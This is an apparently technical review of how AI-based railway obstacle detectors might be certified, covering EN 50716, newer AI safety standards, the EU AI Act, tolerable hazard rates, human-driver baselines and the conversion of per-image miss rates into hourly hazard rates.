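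### Requirements that a network cannot meet

EN 50716 keeps the rule from EN 50128 that source code must be readable, understandable and testable. Gabler and Hiremath conclude that deep learning cannot meet this rule because a network's workings are hidden. This is true of the weights, but the program that runs a network can be short and readable, since it mainly multiplies and adds. A supplier could therefore meet the wording of the rule without showing an assessor anything about how a detector tells a person from a signal post.

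Other requirements cause similar difficulties. In the table below, HR means highly recommended and M means mandatory. A supplier who omits a highly recommended technique must explain what replaces it.

| Requirement in EN 50716 | SIL 1–2 | SIL 3–4 | Difficulty with a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component design with detailed algorithms | HR | HR | Training determines the decision rule, so designers cannot write it down beforehand |
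| Traceability from requirements to code | HR | M | No particular group of weights corresponds to a particular requirement |
| Analysable programs | HR | HR | The program has a simple structure, but the relation between its inputs and outputs is extremely complicated |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | HR | HR | The usual methods check the program that runs the network, and the behaviour depends on the weights |
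| Boundary value analysis | HR | HR | Nobody can specify in pixels where the class of images containing a person ends |
| Impact analysis after a change | HR | M | Retraining can alter every weight, so engineers cannot limit new tests to one part |

Treating the weights as data would not be an easy way to avoid these requirements, because the standards have rules for data too. EN 50716 has separate rules for generic software that engineers configure for each site, such as an interlocking program that needs the track layout of a particular station. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* describes the corresponding rules in EN 50128, under which engineers had to obtain the data correctly from the installation and make sure that they were complete, correct and compatible with the application. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, both standards highly recommend a formal proof that the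 data are correct. Engineers have nothing to check a network's weights against in the way that they can check a track layout against the station.

Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have executed, is the clearest example of why the usual evidence fails. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the supplier can use branch coverage (each decision in the code has gone both ways) together with coverage of either compound conditions or data flow. At component level, the supplier can instead use path coverage, which counts complete routes through the program.

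In an interlocking program, engineers can use low coverage to find missing tests. An unexecuted branch may be the one that handles a broken set of points, and they can add a test for it. A neural network executes almost the same instructions for every image. Many networks use a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The program applies this function to every unit of the network, and a single image normally produces both positive and negative values. One photograph of an empty track can therefore execute every statement and both branches of the function. Coverage would then be 100 per cent, even though nobody had tested whether the detector recognises a person.

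Full path coverage, by contrast, is impractical. If the code makes this decision separately for 1,000 units, it has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) paths, and no test programme could execute more than a tiny fraction of them.

EN 50716 accepts other measures of coverage if the supplier can justify them. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop one possible basis for such a justification in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They analyse a network's layers mathematically and divide all possible input images into classes by how the network processes them. They then test the network statistically and use these classes to argue that the tests have covered the neurons and the connections between layers. This is much closer to the purpose of the coverage requirement than counting executed statements, but a supplier would still need an assessor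 to accept it.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that such adjustments are enough. They studied machinery standards, which assign a SIL and then prescribe measures for it, and argue that this approach can hardly be transferred to machine learning. They propose that each supplier instead argue that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient.

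### The draft amendment of 2026

In April 2026, CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment on AI to EN 50716, with comments due by 26 June. The draft adds guidance but no new technical requirements. It changes the clauses on support tools and software architecture, the tables of techniques, and the AI part of Annex C, and its guidance covers generative AI. The draft's catalogue entry gives April 2027 as the planned publication date.

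The committee wanted to correct misunderstandings about the AI provisions without relaxing them. In its reasons for the amendment, it states that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage, so less restrictive provisions are difficult for now. It planned to clarify that Table A.3 is mainly about the architecture of software for safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to development tools. The table would therefore apply to a neural network that controls the brakes, but not strictly to a chatbot that an engineer uses to draft test cases. The committee also planned to give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. None of these plans would change the grade for SIL 1 to SIL 4.

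### Newer documents on AI and safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), connects AI with IEC 61508. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI errors, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements that a supplier could claim to meet. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, it recommends protective architectures, robust training methods and monitoring during operation, and treats code coverage as inapplicable to AI. They describe its more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as still under development.

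Peleska and colleagues consider the CENELEC standards inapplicable to the AI part of a driverless freight train, so they use two standards from outside the railways. The American standard ANSI/UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous systems. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working detector cannot recognise a person in fog. Peleska and colleagues apply these two standards only to the component that interprets the sensor data and keep the rest of the train control system under the CENELEC standards.

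They conclude that suppliers could certify driverless freight trains and metros on an open network in this way. They exclude high-speed passenger trains because they know of no obstacle detection reliable enough above 120 km/h. They call this a thought experiment, and no railway authority has to accept its result. The examples and checklists in UL 4600 also come mostly from road traffic, so they would need adapting for railways. Braband and Schäbe, who examined a 2019 draft, add that UL 4600 specifies what developers should argue but not how. Its preface states that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

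ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is an automotive specification for AI safety. Zeller and Schnitzer describe its four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Each phase produces evidence for the safety argument. The specification does not set the AI safety requirements, so a developer still has to decide how many misses are acceptable.

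Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also present DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025), a German specification for defining and maintaining operational design domains. One of its aims is to let a system detect when it has left its domain. They give the example of a model that inspects welds in photographs, for which experts limited the image brightness, the rotation of the image to 30 degrees either way and the displacement of the workpiece to 5 millimetres. An open railway line has many more conditions to define, and some of them, such as how people behave near the track, are hard to measure. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that if a change in the input data requires retraining, the operational design domain may also need revision, which is slow and expensive.

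These documents would help a supplier organise a detector's development and collect evidence, but none gives a miss rate that the supplier could compare with a TFFR. Braband and Schäbe mention that Putzer attempted to create such a measure in 2019. He proposed a rate called λ_AI, which was meant to resemble a hazard rate, but they found no concise definition of it.

### The AI Act and the railway authorities

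Lefebvre Renard and colleagues state that many railway applications are "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and therefore must meet strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. The classification is often correct, but for trains most of these duties do not follow directly from it.

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by an EU law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I includes Directive (EU) 2016/797 on the interoperability of the rail system, so an obstacle detector that replaces the driver's view on a main line would normally be high-risk. However, the directive is in Section B of the annex, along with laws on aircraft, cars and marine equipment. For these products, Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024 excludes nearly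 all the usual duties for high-risk systems.

The Act instead amends the railway directive. When the European Commission adopts technical rules for AI safety components under the directive, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. These include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act does not quantify. A supplier of obstacle detectors would have to comply with the resulting railway rules.

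Annex III contains a separate list of high-risk uses. It includes safety components for managing road traffic and for supplying water, gas, heating and electricity, but not for managing rail traffic. Railway companies can still have direct duties under the Act for other systems, such as software that selects job applicants.

The technical rules for trains are mostly in the technical specifications for interoperability, which the EU Agency for Railways drafts and the Commission adopts. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, in 2021 there was no French or European work specifically on certifying AI for railways, and the authorities preferred to keep updating these specifications. The specification for locomotives and passenger vehicles has a procedure for "innovative solutions" that do not fit the existing rules. The manufacturer describes the solution and asks for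 an opinion. If the opinion is favourable, the authorities develop the missing requirements and an assessment method and add them to the specification. Otherwise, the manufacturer cannot use the solution. An AI obstacle detector could go through this procedure, but the authorities would first have to agree on how to assess one.

Gabler and Hiremath report that Australia's national rail safety regulator recommends that operators set quantitative safety targets for major projects, although elsewhere in the same paper they call the targets mandatory. They expect operators to keep using THRs whether or not a system contains AI. An Australian operator that wanted an AI obstacle detector would therefore have to derive a target for it from the risks of its own line.

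## What hazard rate must an AI obstacle detector meet?

No railway standard gives a tolerable hazard rate (THR) for missed obstacles. Several researchers propose 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one miss in 1,140 years of continuous operation, and associate it with SIL 3. Other published targets range from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and one German project limits misses to 1 per cent of obstacles instead of setting an hourly rate.

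As with any other hazard, a railway can set the target before anyone designs the detector. The German research project ATO-RISK worked this way. Its contract covered risk acceptance criteria for trains at GoA 3 and GoA 4 and excluded any assessment of particular technical designs.

The need for a numerical target depends on how the railway will use the detector. Gabler and Hiremath imagine a simple line where a camera system reads trackside markers and stops the train before wrongly set points. The operator could argue that the system improves on existing safety and introduce it without meeting any numerical target. If the railway relied on the system as safety-critical, however, it would need an objective measure of performance. Similarly, an obstacle detector that replaces the driver needs a target more than one that assists the driver.

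### The SIL 3 proposal

The figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour comes from French research on main-line automation, with the operator SNCF and the manufacturer Alstom as partners. Gleirscher and colleagues take it from Rangra, Sallak and colleagues (2018), *Risk and Safety Analysis of Main Line Autonomous Train Operation*, and apply it to driverless freight trains. They argue that a freight train's collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train's. In the SIL table, 10⁻⁷ is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, so a SIL 3 function must have a hazard rate below it.

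This justification is mainly about the risk to people on the train. According to *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022), most victims are outside the train. Each year, 250 to 300 people die at level crossings on European railways, and moving trains kill over 600 others, not counting suicides. A freight train is as dangerous to a person on the track as a passenger train at the same speed. The justification therefore supports a stricter target for passenger trains but does not show that 10⁻⁷ is strict enough for freight.

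ATO-RISK used a different method, a scoring method from a German standard, because its team, which included Braband and Schäbe, had too little German data for a fully numerical analysis. The analyst first decides what kind of accident a failure could cause, erring on the severe side. The analyst then gives credit for barriers, which are other protections that could still prevent the accident, and reads the safety requirement from a matrix. The method is calibrated to the level of risk already accepted on German main lines.

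Gleirscher and colleagues report that ATO-RISK confirmed SIL 3 as the strictest level for obstacle detection and described technical and operational conditions in which a weaker level might be acceptable. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that ATO-RISK's results for selected driving functions ranged from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. Both accounts give SIL 3 as the strictest level, but only the second makes it the exception. The difference is large because the highest failure rate allowed under SIL 1 is 100 times the highest allowed under SIL 3.

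Under ATO-RISK's method, a lower SIL is justified if the likely accident is less severe or there are more effective barriers. The project distinguished passenger trains from freight trains and divided speeds into bands at 40, 80 and 160 km/h. The case for SIL 1 or SIL 2 would therefore be stronger for a slow freight train on a fenced line than for a fast passenger train on a line with level crossings.

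Barriers also determined the integrity levels in Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), which covers parts of automatic driving other than perception, the subject of a separate study. The analysts counted automatic train protection as a barrier, for example, because it prevents overspeeding whatever the automatic driving module does. Even so, they could not confirm the designers' assumption that Basic Integrity was sufficient for that module. An obstacle detector has fewer barriers behind it, because automatic train protection does not react to a person or a fallen tree.

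### The European design targets

In the EU, suppliers of on-board control and signalling equipment must follow the common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, place obstacle detection in this category. The regulation offers the same three routes as EN 50126-2: applying a code of practice, comparison with an existing system, and explicit risk estimation. Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning, which leaves the other two routes.

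For explicit estimation, a 2015 amendment (Regulation 2015/1136) set two design targets for electronic systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that affects many people and kills several, it may occur at most once in 10⁹ operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is once in 10⁷ operating hours. A supplier who meets the relevant target does not have to reduce the risk further.

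Both limits could apply to the same obstacle detector. Missing a pedestrian would usually kill one person, which suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But Rosić and colleagues classify railway vehicles, construction materials and large deposits of earth or stone on the track as obstacles with catastrophic consequences. For a detector on a full passenger train, these obstacles suggest a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The supplier could apply the stricter limit to every obstacle or set a separate limit for each class.

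The regulation also allows a weaker target for a particular hazard if the supplier can show that this target maintains the country's existing level of safety. To use this option, the supplier has to know how safe the railway is with drivers.

### Fatality-weighted injuries

The Australian severity scale described earlier expresses harm in fatality-weighted injuries. It also gives minor injuries that need not be reported a weight of 0.001. Gabler and Hiremath give the example of an incident with two deaths, five serious injuries, ten reportable minor injuries and 15 non-reportable ones:

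2 × 1 + 5 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.005 + 15 × 0.001 = 2.565.

They also cite an Australian total of 5.7 per year for accidents involving moving trains, such as level-crossing collisions, based on annual averages of 5.15 deaths, 4.49 serious injuries and 19.72 minor injuries.

An operator can convert a limit on harm into a THR. In an invented example, the operator accepts 0.01 fatality-weighted injuries per year from missed obstacles, its trains run for 100,000 hours a year, and the average miss causes 0.5 fatality-weighted injuries. The THR is then

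0.01 / (0.5 × 100,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

If the average miss causes only 0.05, perhaps because most obstacles are branches and boxes, the THR is ten times higher. The operator has no service record for an AI detector, so it would have to estimate this average from accidents involving trains with human drivers. Gabler and Hiremath consider the scale useful for monitoring a railway that already uses AI, but say it does not give enough confidence to introduce AI into a safety-critical system.

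### The driver as a reference system

Tagiew and Balaji, who work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, argue that a supplier can use the human driver as the existing system for comparison. Under Regulation 402/2013, such a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work in similar conditions. Tagiew and Balaji regard an ordinary colour camera as similar enough to the human eye. A supplier whose detector has dissimilar inputs would need another reference system or another way to justify its target hazard rate. The choice of technology can therefore limit how a supplier justifies the target, even though it does not change the harm from a missed obstacle.

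The German project safe.trAIn (2025) aimed for performance "overall as good as driver" and set a maximum failure probability of 1 per cent per demand. It defined failure probability as the share of obstacles the detector misses in labelled validation data for a set of scenarios. The project chose a probability per demand because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. A detector that misses 1 per cent of obstacles would meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour only if its train encountered an obstacle less than once in 100,000 hours.

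Engineers can calculate a driver's error probability without observing any drivers. In the Railway Action Reliability Assessment (RARA), the analyst finds the generic task that best matches the driver's task and looks up its error probability. The analyst then multiplies this by factors for conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure. Suppose the listed probability is 0.001 and severe time pressure would make errors 11 times as likely. If the analyst judges that half of this effect applies, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × (11 − 1) = 6, and the error probability is 0.006. The result depends heavily on the analyst's judgements. Tagiew and Balaji describe this kind of analysis as the least realistic source of human error figures, behind accident records, simulators and field experiments.

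Thomas and Conrad say that a simplistic assumption that drivers have an error probability of "10⁻³/hr" would lead to comparatively high safety objectives. The figure mixes a probability with a rate. As an hourly rate, it is 100 times higher than the upper limit of SIL 1. They probably mean something closer to a probability per obstacle, which would be ten times stricter than safe.trAIn's target.

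Field measurements show why drivers often cannot stop in time. The first four rows below come from German experiments and the last two from Japanese accident records, all collected by Tagiew and Balaji. The right-hand column gives the highest speed from which a train braking at 1 m/s² could stop within the detection distance if the driver reacted instantly.

| Object | Typical detection distance | Highest speed for stopping in time |
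|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 102 km/h |
| Passenger car, by day | 300 m | 88 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 79 km/h |
| Person or passenger car, at night | below 60 m | below 39 km/h |
| Fallen tree | 60 m | 39 km/h |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | 28 km/h |

Tagiew and Balaji also present 711 measurements from two simulator studies with 43 qualified drivers. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, on or near a straight track. The cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead. They appeared far more often than real obstacles do, and the drivers knew they would not have to brake. The data include reaction times and distances for different speeds, cube sizes and colour contrasts. However, neither the project report nor the cleaned data show how many cubes the drivers missed, so the studies do not yet provide a human miss rate to compare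 with a detector's.

Tagiew and Balaji cite an accident analysis by Lahneche and colleagues for the share of collisions that drivers avoid. The analysis covers an undisclosed European region from January 2022 to January 2024. It estimates that drivers can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 40 per cent, and 12 per cent in all conditions.

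This makes the driver a weak baseline. If a detector only had to avoid the same share of collisions, it could fail to prevent 88 per cent of them and still pass. Even a perfect detector could not prevent some of these collisions, because some people step onto the track when the train is already too close to stop. For the same reason, the figure does not show that drivers overlook 88 per cent of obstacles. A fairer test would compare how far away the driver and the detector recognise the same object in the same conditions, or count only the cases in which earlier detection would have changed the outcome.

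Rosić and colleagues nevertheless treat the driver's level of safety as the minimum. They see no strong argument for demanding more from obstacle detectors, since the EU's safety objectives are based on the level that railways have already achieved. They are stricter about technical failures than about how well the detector must see. For these failures, they want the same SIL as for other on-board control equipment, and they discuss bringing the AI up to SIL 4.

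### A survey of Serbian drivers

Accident statistics alone do not show how safe drivers are. Rosić and colleagues explain that most encounters with obstacles cause no harm and never enter the statistics. A recorded collision may also be a partial success if the driver could not avoid it but braked early enough to make it less severe. The records also do not distinguish obstacles in enough detail.

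In 2020 they therefore surveyed 68 drivers from three Serbian operators. The drivers, who had an average of 21.7 years' experience, reported which dangerous events they had encountered, how often, and how they had responded.

| Obstacle | Drivers who had a collision | Collisions | Drivers who had a near miss | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another train | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Object that endangers the train | 22 | 27 | 41 | 54 |
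| Level-crossing user | 49 | 69 | 67 | 217 |
| Person | 51 | 53 | 66 | 255 |
| Large animal | 14 | 18 | 21 | 37 |

Near misses make up 77 per cent of the 743 events, far more than the 12 or 28 per cent of collisions avoided in the accident analysis. The 77 per cent is not the drivers' success rate, because a near miss may mean that the driver braked in time or that the person walked off the track.

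The numbers are also approximate. About 93 per cent of the drivers gave exact figures only for collisions with railway vehicles, landslides and people, and mostly estimated how often other events occurred. Rosić and colleagues therefore took their frequencies mainly from the Danish safety authority, which in 2019 recorded 13 serious accidents, 186 minor accidents and over 1,200 other dangerous events related to obstacles. They used the survey to fill gaps, such as near misses with large animals, which no European country's safety reports include.

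The survey still gives a rough idea of how often trains meet obstacles. The 68 drivers had about 1,480 years of experience in total, so each had, on average, a dangerous event about once every two years. If a driver spends 1,000 hours a year driving, that is one event in 2,000 hours. A detector that missed 1 per cent of these obstacles would have a hazard rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band and 50 times the proposed limit of 10⁻⁷. The targets set by safe.trAIn and by Rangra and colleagues are therefore far apart, at least for a railway like Serbia's.

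### False alarms as a second hazard

Drivers do not brake for everything they see. According to Rosić and colleagues, the Serbian drivers would sound a warning without braking for a railway worker on the track, because workers know how to move away in time, but they would brake early for a small child. They worry more about a car approaching a level crossing at high speed than about a nearer car that is already leaving the crossing. Small branches and empty boxes usually need no response.

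A detector that stopped the train for all of these would follow the traditional railway principle of assuming the worst. Rosić and colleagues warn that this principle has limits here, because emergency braking can derail a train. Stopping in a tunnel, on a viaduct or on a steep gradient can also be dangerous. With no staff on board, the procedures after a stop take far longer than with a driver.

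An unnecessary stop is therefore a separate hazard and needs its own target. Thomas and Conrad list the avoidance of unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal alongside the recognition of people and dangerous objects, but they give no numerical limit for it. A railway could derive one from the places where a stop is unsafe. Suppose it accepts one unnecessary stop in such a place per 100,000 hours, and its trains spend 5 per cent of their running time there. If false alarms are equally likely everywhere, the limit for all unnecessary stops is

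10⁻⁵ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or one in 5,000 hours for each train. With 100 trains running continuously, one of them would still stop for nothing about every two days.

The detector has to meet both this limit and the limit on misses with the same settings, but lowering the braking threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. A graded response makes this easier. The train could sound its horn at a low threshold, since an unnecessary warning does little harm, and brake only at a higher one. However, a horn cannot clear a fallen tree or a stalled car from the track, so the miss rate for these obstacles has to be measured at the braking threshold.

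## How does an error rate per image become a hazard rate per hour?

Engineers convert an error rate per image into a hazard rate per hour in two steps. They first estimate the probability that the detector misses an obstacle throughout the train's approach, then multiply it by the number of obstacles the train meets per hour. The first step is difficult because a detector that misses an obstacle in one image will probably miss it in the next one too.

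### Images, encounters and hours

AI developers typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that this falls short of the rates in the SIL table. They may be right, but accuracy is a share of images or other inputs, whereas a THR is a number of events per hour. Similarly, knowing that 1 per cent of a shop's customers complain isn't enough to work out how many complaints it gets per day.

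Three figures describe how often an obstacle detector misses something:

- The miss rate per image is the share of images containing an obstacle in which the detector reports none.
- The miss probability per demand is the share of encounters in which the detector fails to report the obstacle while the train can still stop.
- The hazard rate is the number of such failed encounters per hour of operation.

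Accuracy is none of these, because it also counts the images of clear track that the detector gets right, and on a railway nearly all images show clear track. Suppose a camera takes three images a second, or 259,200 a day. If the train meets two obstacles a day and each is in view for nine seconds, only 54 of those images contain an obstacle. A detector that always reported clear track would be 99.98 per cent accurate and would miss every obstacle. A detector that correctly classified 99 per cent of clear images would raise a false alarm in 108 images an hour.

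### From encounters to hours

The formula that connects encounters with hours is

hazard rate = demands per hour × probability of a miss per demand.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands per 24 hours, counting both obstacles and occasions when something such as dense fog degrades the images. If the hazard rate may not exceed 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit proposed for freight trains, the allowance is

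10⁻⁷ / (2/24) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter.

The detector may therefore miss about one obstacle in 830,000.

The highest permissible miss probability per encounter depends as much on the demand rate as on the hazard rate limit. The table below gives this probability for three values of each. The middle row uses the rough demand rate from the survey of Serbian drivers.

| Obstacles met | Limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour | Limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour | Limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour |
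|---|---|---|---|
| Two per 24 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One per 2,000 hours | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One per 100,000 hours | No limit | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |

If a detector finds 99 per cent of obstacles, its hazard rate on the busiest line in the table would be about 80 times even the weakest limit. On the quietest line, it would just meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The same detection rate can therefore be far too low on one line and adequate on another, even when it is measured per encounter. The demand rate for the busiest line is an assumption and the one for the quietest line comes largely from drivers' memories, so a railway would have to count the obstacles on its own line before using either allowance.

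The miss probability also has to be an average over encounters with obstacles, not over hours. Suppose storms make up 5 per cent of operating time, and obstacles are ten times as common and ten times as likely to be missed in storms as in other weather. If an engineer averages the demand rate and the miss probability separately over the year and multiplies the two averages, the result is only about a third of the true hazard rate. The engineer can avoid this error by calculating a hazard rate for each kind of weather and averaging these rates, weighted by each kind's share of operating time.

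### Why images are not independent trials

Developers usually test detectors on separate images, so they know the miss rate per image better than the miss probability per encounter. Calculating the second from the first may be misleading. A train at 120 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 556 metres to stop. If the camera can see an obstacle about 860 metres ahead, the detector has about 300 metres, or nine seconds, to report it. At three images a second, the detector can use 27 images.

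Gleirscher and colleagues judged in 2023 that published results did not support a misclassification probability below 2 per cent. If the detector missed the obstacle in 2 per cent of images and every image were an independent trial, the probability of missing it in all 27 would be

0.02²⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

This is far below any railway target, but it is meaningless because the misses are correlated. As in Pai's example of the taxiing aircraft, the images show the same object in nearly the same conditions.

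Now suppose that 1 per cent of obstacles are invisible to the model, meaning that it misses them in every image, and that it misses each of the others in about 1 per cent of images. The average miss rate per image is still 2 per cent. However, the probability of missing an obstacle throughout the approach is now 0.01, more than 8,000 times the allowance of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The general formula is

P(miss) = q + (1 − q) · rⁿ

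where q is the share of invisible obstacles, r is the miss rate per image for the rest, and n is the number of images. With more images the second term soon disappears, but q stays the same. A camera that took 30 images a second instead of three would still miss 1 per cent of obstacles.

The table below compares different assumptions about the same detector, with a miss rate of 2 per cent per image and two demands a day.

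| Assumption about the 27 images | Miss probability per encounter | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every image is an independent trial | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 1 per cent of obstacles are invisible to the model | 0.01 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The model gives the same result for all 27 images | 0.02 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

The last row is the worst case. A detector cannot be more likely to miss an obstacle in every image than in a single image, so a supplier who knows only the miss rate per image can use it as a cautious estimate of the miss probability per encounter. This holds if the train brakes after a single detection. If the software waits for several detections to avoid false alarms, the probability of reacting too late can be higher than the miss rate per image. The test images must also resemble those from real encounters, particularly in distance. A detector may find almost every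 obstacle at 100 metres but very few at 700, and a train travelling at 120 km/h can stop in time only if the detector finds the obstacle while it is still far away.

*RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an invisible obstacle, a bicycle lying across the left rail in a sequence of 20 video frames. The detector had been trained on railway images, with extra labels for obstacles such as people and vehicles, but it reported "No objects" in all 20 frames. If it had a 2 per cent chance of missing the bicycle in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of missing it in all 20 would be about 10⁻³⁴. Zhang and colleagues chose the sequence as an extreme test, so it cannot be used to estimate q, but it does rule out independence.

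Their system has a second, larger model that examines the images itself when the detector's log stays empty, and this model recognised the bicycle. On an ordinary line the log is empty nearly all the time, so the larger model would have to run almost continuously. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its delay could be a problem in practice.

Unfamiliar objects are one reason for such misses. According to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), an AI method with a single camera cannot detect kinds of object that nobody labelled in its training data. That is probably too absolute, since a detector may mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one and still raise the alarm. But the share of invisible obstacles depends heavily on which kinds of object the developers labelled, and a test set with the same labels will not reveal that share.

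The same problem arises in research on self-driving cars. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car that followed another vehicle and sometimes failed to detect it. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75 per cent, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap without a detection had a much greater effect. Many short gaps are fairly harmless because the car can still react between them.

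Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, show how much depends on the unit of counting. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a traffic situation where an error would cause a collision. To illustrate the method, they ran an academic lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving (25,200 frames). The detector made three safety-relevant misses, lasting 17 frames in total.

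Counting frames gives 12.1 misses per hour, which the paper misprints as 12.1 per second, while counting events gives 2.1 per hour. With the paper's traffic data, the average time between serious collisions is about 0.4 hours using the frame count and a little over two hours using the event count. The human average on German motorways is about 130,000 hours, so this detector falls far short either way, but the choice of count could change the verdict for a better detector. Oboril and colleagues used the frame count and admit that it gives the same error rate for one miss lasting 500 frames as for 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the consequences differ greatly.

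The hazard depends on a sequence of errors, but the perception component processes one frame at a time. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, therefore requires the developer to supply a "linking expression", a formula that gives an upper bound on the probability of the dangerous sequence in terms of the error patterns in single frames. The formula can differ between conditions, such as clear weather and fog. The equation with q above is a simple linking expression for obstacles, and a supplier who used it would need evidence for the value of q.

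### A conversion that divides instead of multiplying

Gabler and Hiremath give one of the few published conversions from an image-level error rate to a railway target. They suggest that the camera-based train protection system that reads trackside marker boards should fail to interpret a board correctly no more than 0.001 per cent of the time over any third of a second. They equate this with a TFFR of about 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is slightly stricter than the SIL 4 band.

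An hour contains 10,800 intervals of a third of a second, and the published figure is what results from dividing by that number:

0.00001 / 10,800 = 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰.

But each interval is another opportunity to fail, so the rate per hour must be higher than the probability per interval. If a board were in view in every interval, and each error counted as a failure, the correct calculation would be

0.00001 × 10,800 = 0.108 per hour,

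or one failure about every nine hours. The two results differ by a factor of about 117 million. Division also leads to an absurd conclusion: a system that made twice as many decisions per hour, with the same error probability for each, would appear to fail half as often.

The hazard rate of 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would be correct if the system had to read only one board in 10,800 hours and had a 0.001 per cent probability of failing to read it. That is one board in about 15 months of continuous running, far too few for a train that uses the boards to work out its position. With one board per kilometre and a speed of 60 km/h, the train would pass 60 boards an hour. If it misread one in 100,000 of them for as long as they were in view, the rate would be 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

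Such errors can cause the system to fail to enforce a movement authority, and Gabler and Hiremath also propose a limit of one such failure per 100 million train kilometres. At 60 km/h this is 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band. The two limits are compatible if the train misreads boards at 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and one misreading in 1,000 leads to a failure of enforcement. They are hard to reconcile if it misreads boards at only 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, because enforcement failures would then be about 650 times as frequent as the misreadings that supposedly cause them.

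Multiplying by all 10,800 intervals is appropriate for an obstacle detector's false alarms, since almost every image shows clear track and any of them can trigger one. At 0.001 per cent per image, the detector would raise 0.108 false alarms an hour. The earlier example allowed one unnecessary stop in 5,000 hours, so a train that braked for every false alarm could make up to 540 times as many unnecessary stops as allowed. There would be fewer stops if the false alarms came in clusters, for instance if the same shadow caused several in a row.

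### What developers report

Published results for railway detectors rarely include a miss probability per encounter. Tagiew and Balaji call obstacle detection the hardest of the driver's functions that a technical system has to take over, and say that its performance is difficult to quantify because too few measurements have been published. Several papers from 2026 report high scores, but most of these scores don't measure the miss probability per encounter.

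The highest figure comes from *Towards intelligent railway monitoring* (Mai, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2026), whose model achieved a balanced accuracy of 99.46 per cent, the average of its success rates for each class of object. The test used 2,003 drone images of a 378-metre stretch of track in Tiruchirappalli, India. Each image belonged to one of six classes: iron rod, boulder, branch, jerrycan, person or barrel. Since all six are obstacles, the model could not report an obstructed track as clear, which is what a miss means on a railway. When it misclassified a barrel, it most often labelled it a jerrycan, an error that would make little difference to the safety of a train. Mai and colleagues also ran a separate analysis with 260 images of clear track, cropped from the same photographs.

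They compare their score with an earlier study's mean precision of 96.88 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so a detector that raised one correct alarm and missed every other obstacle would have a precision of 100 per cent. The comparison therefore does not show which model would miss fewer obstacles.

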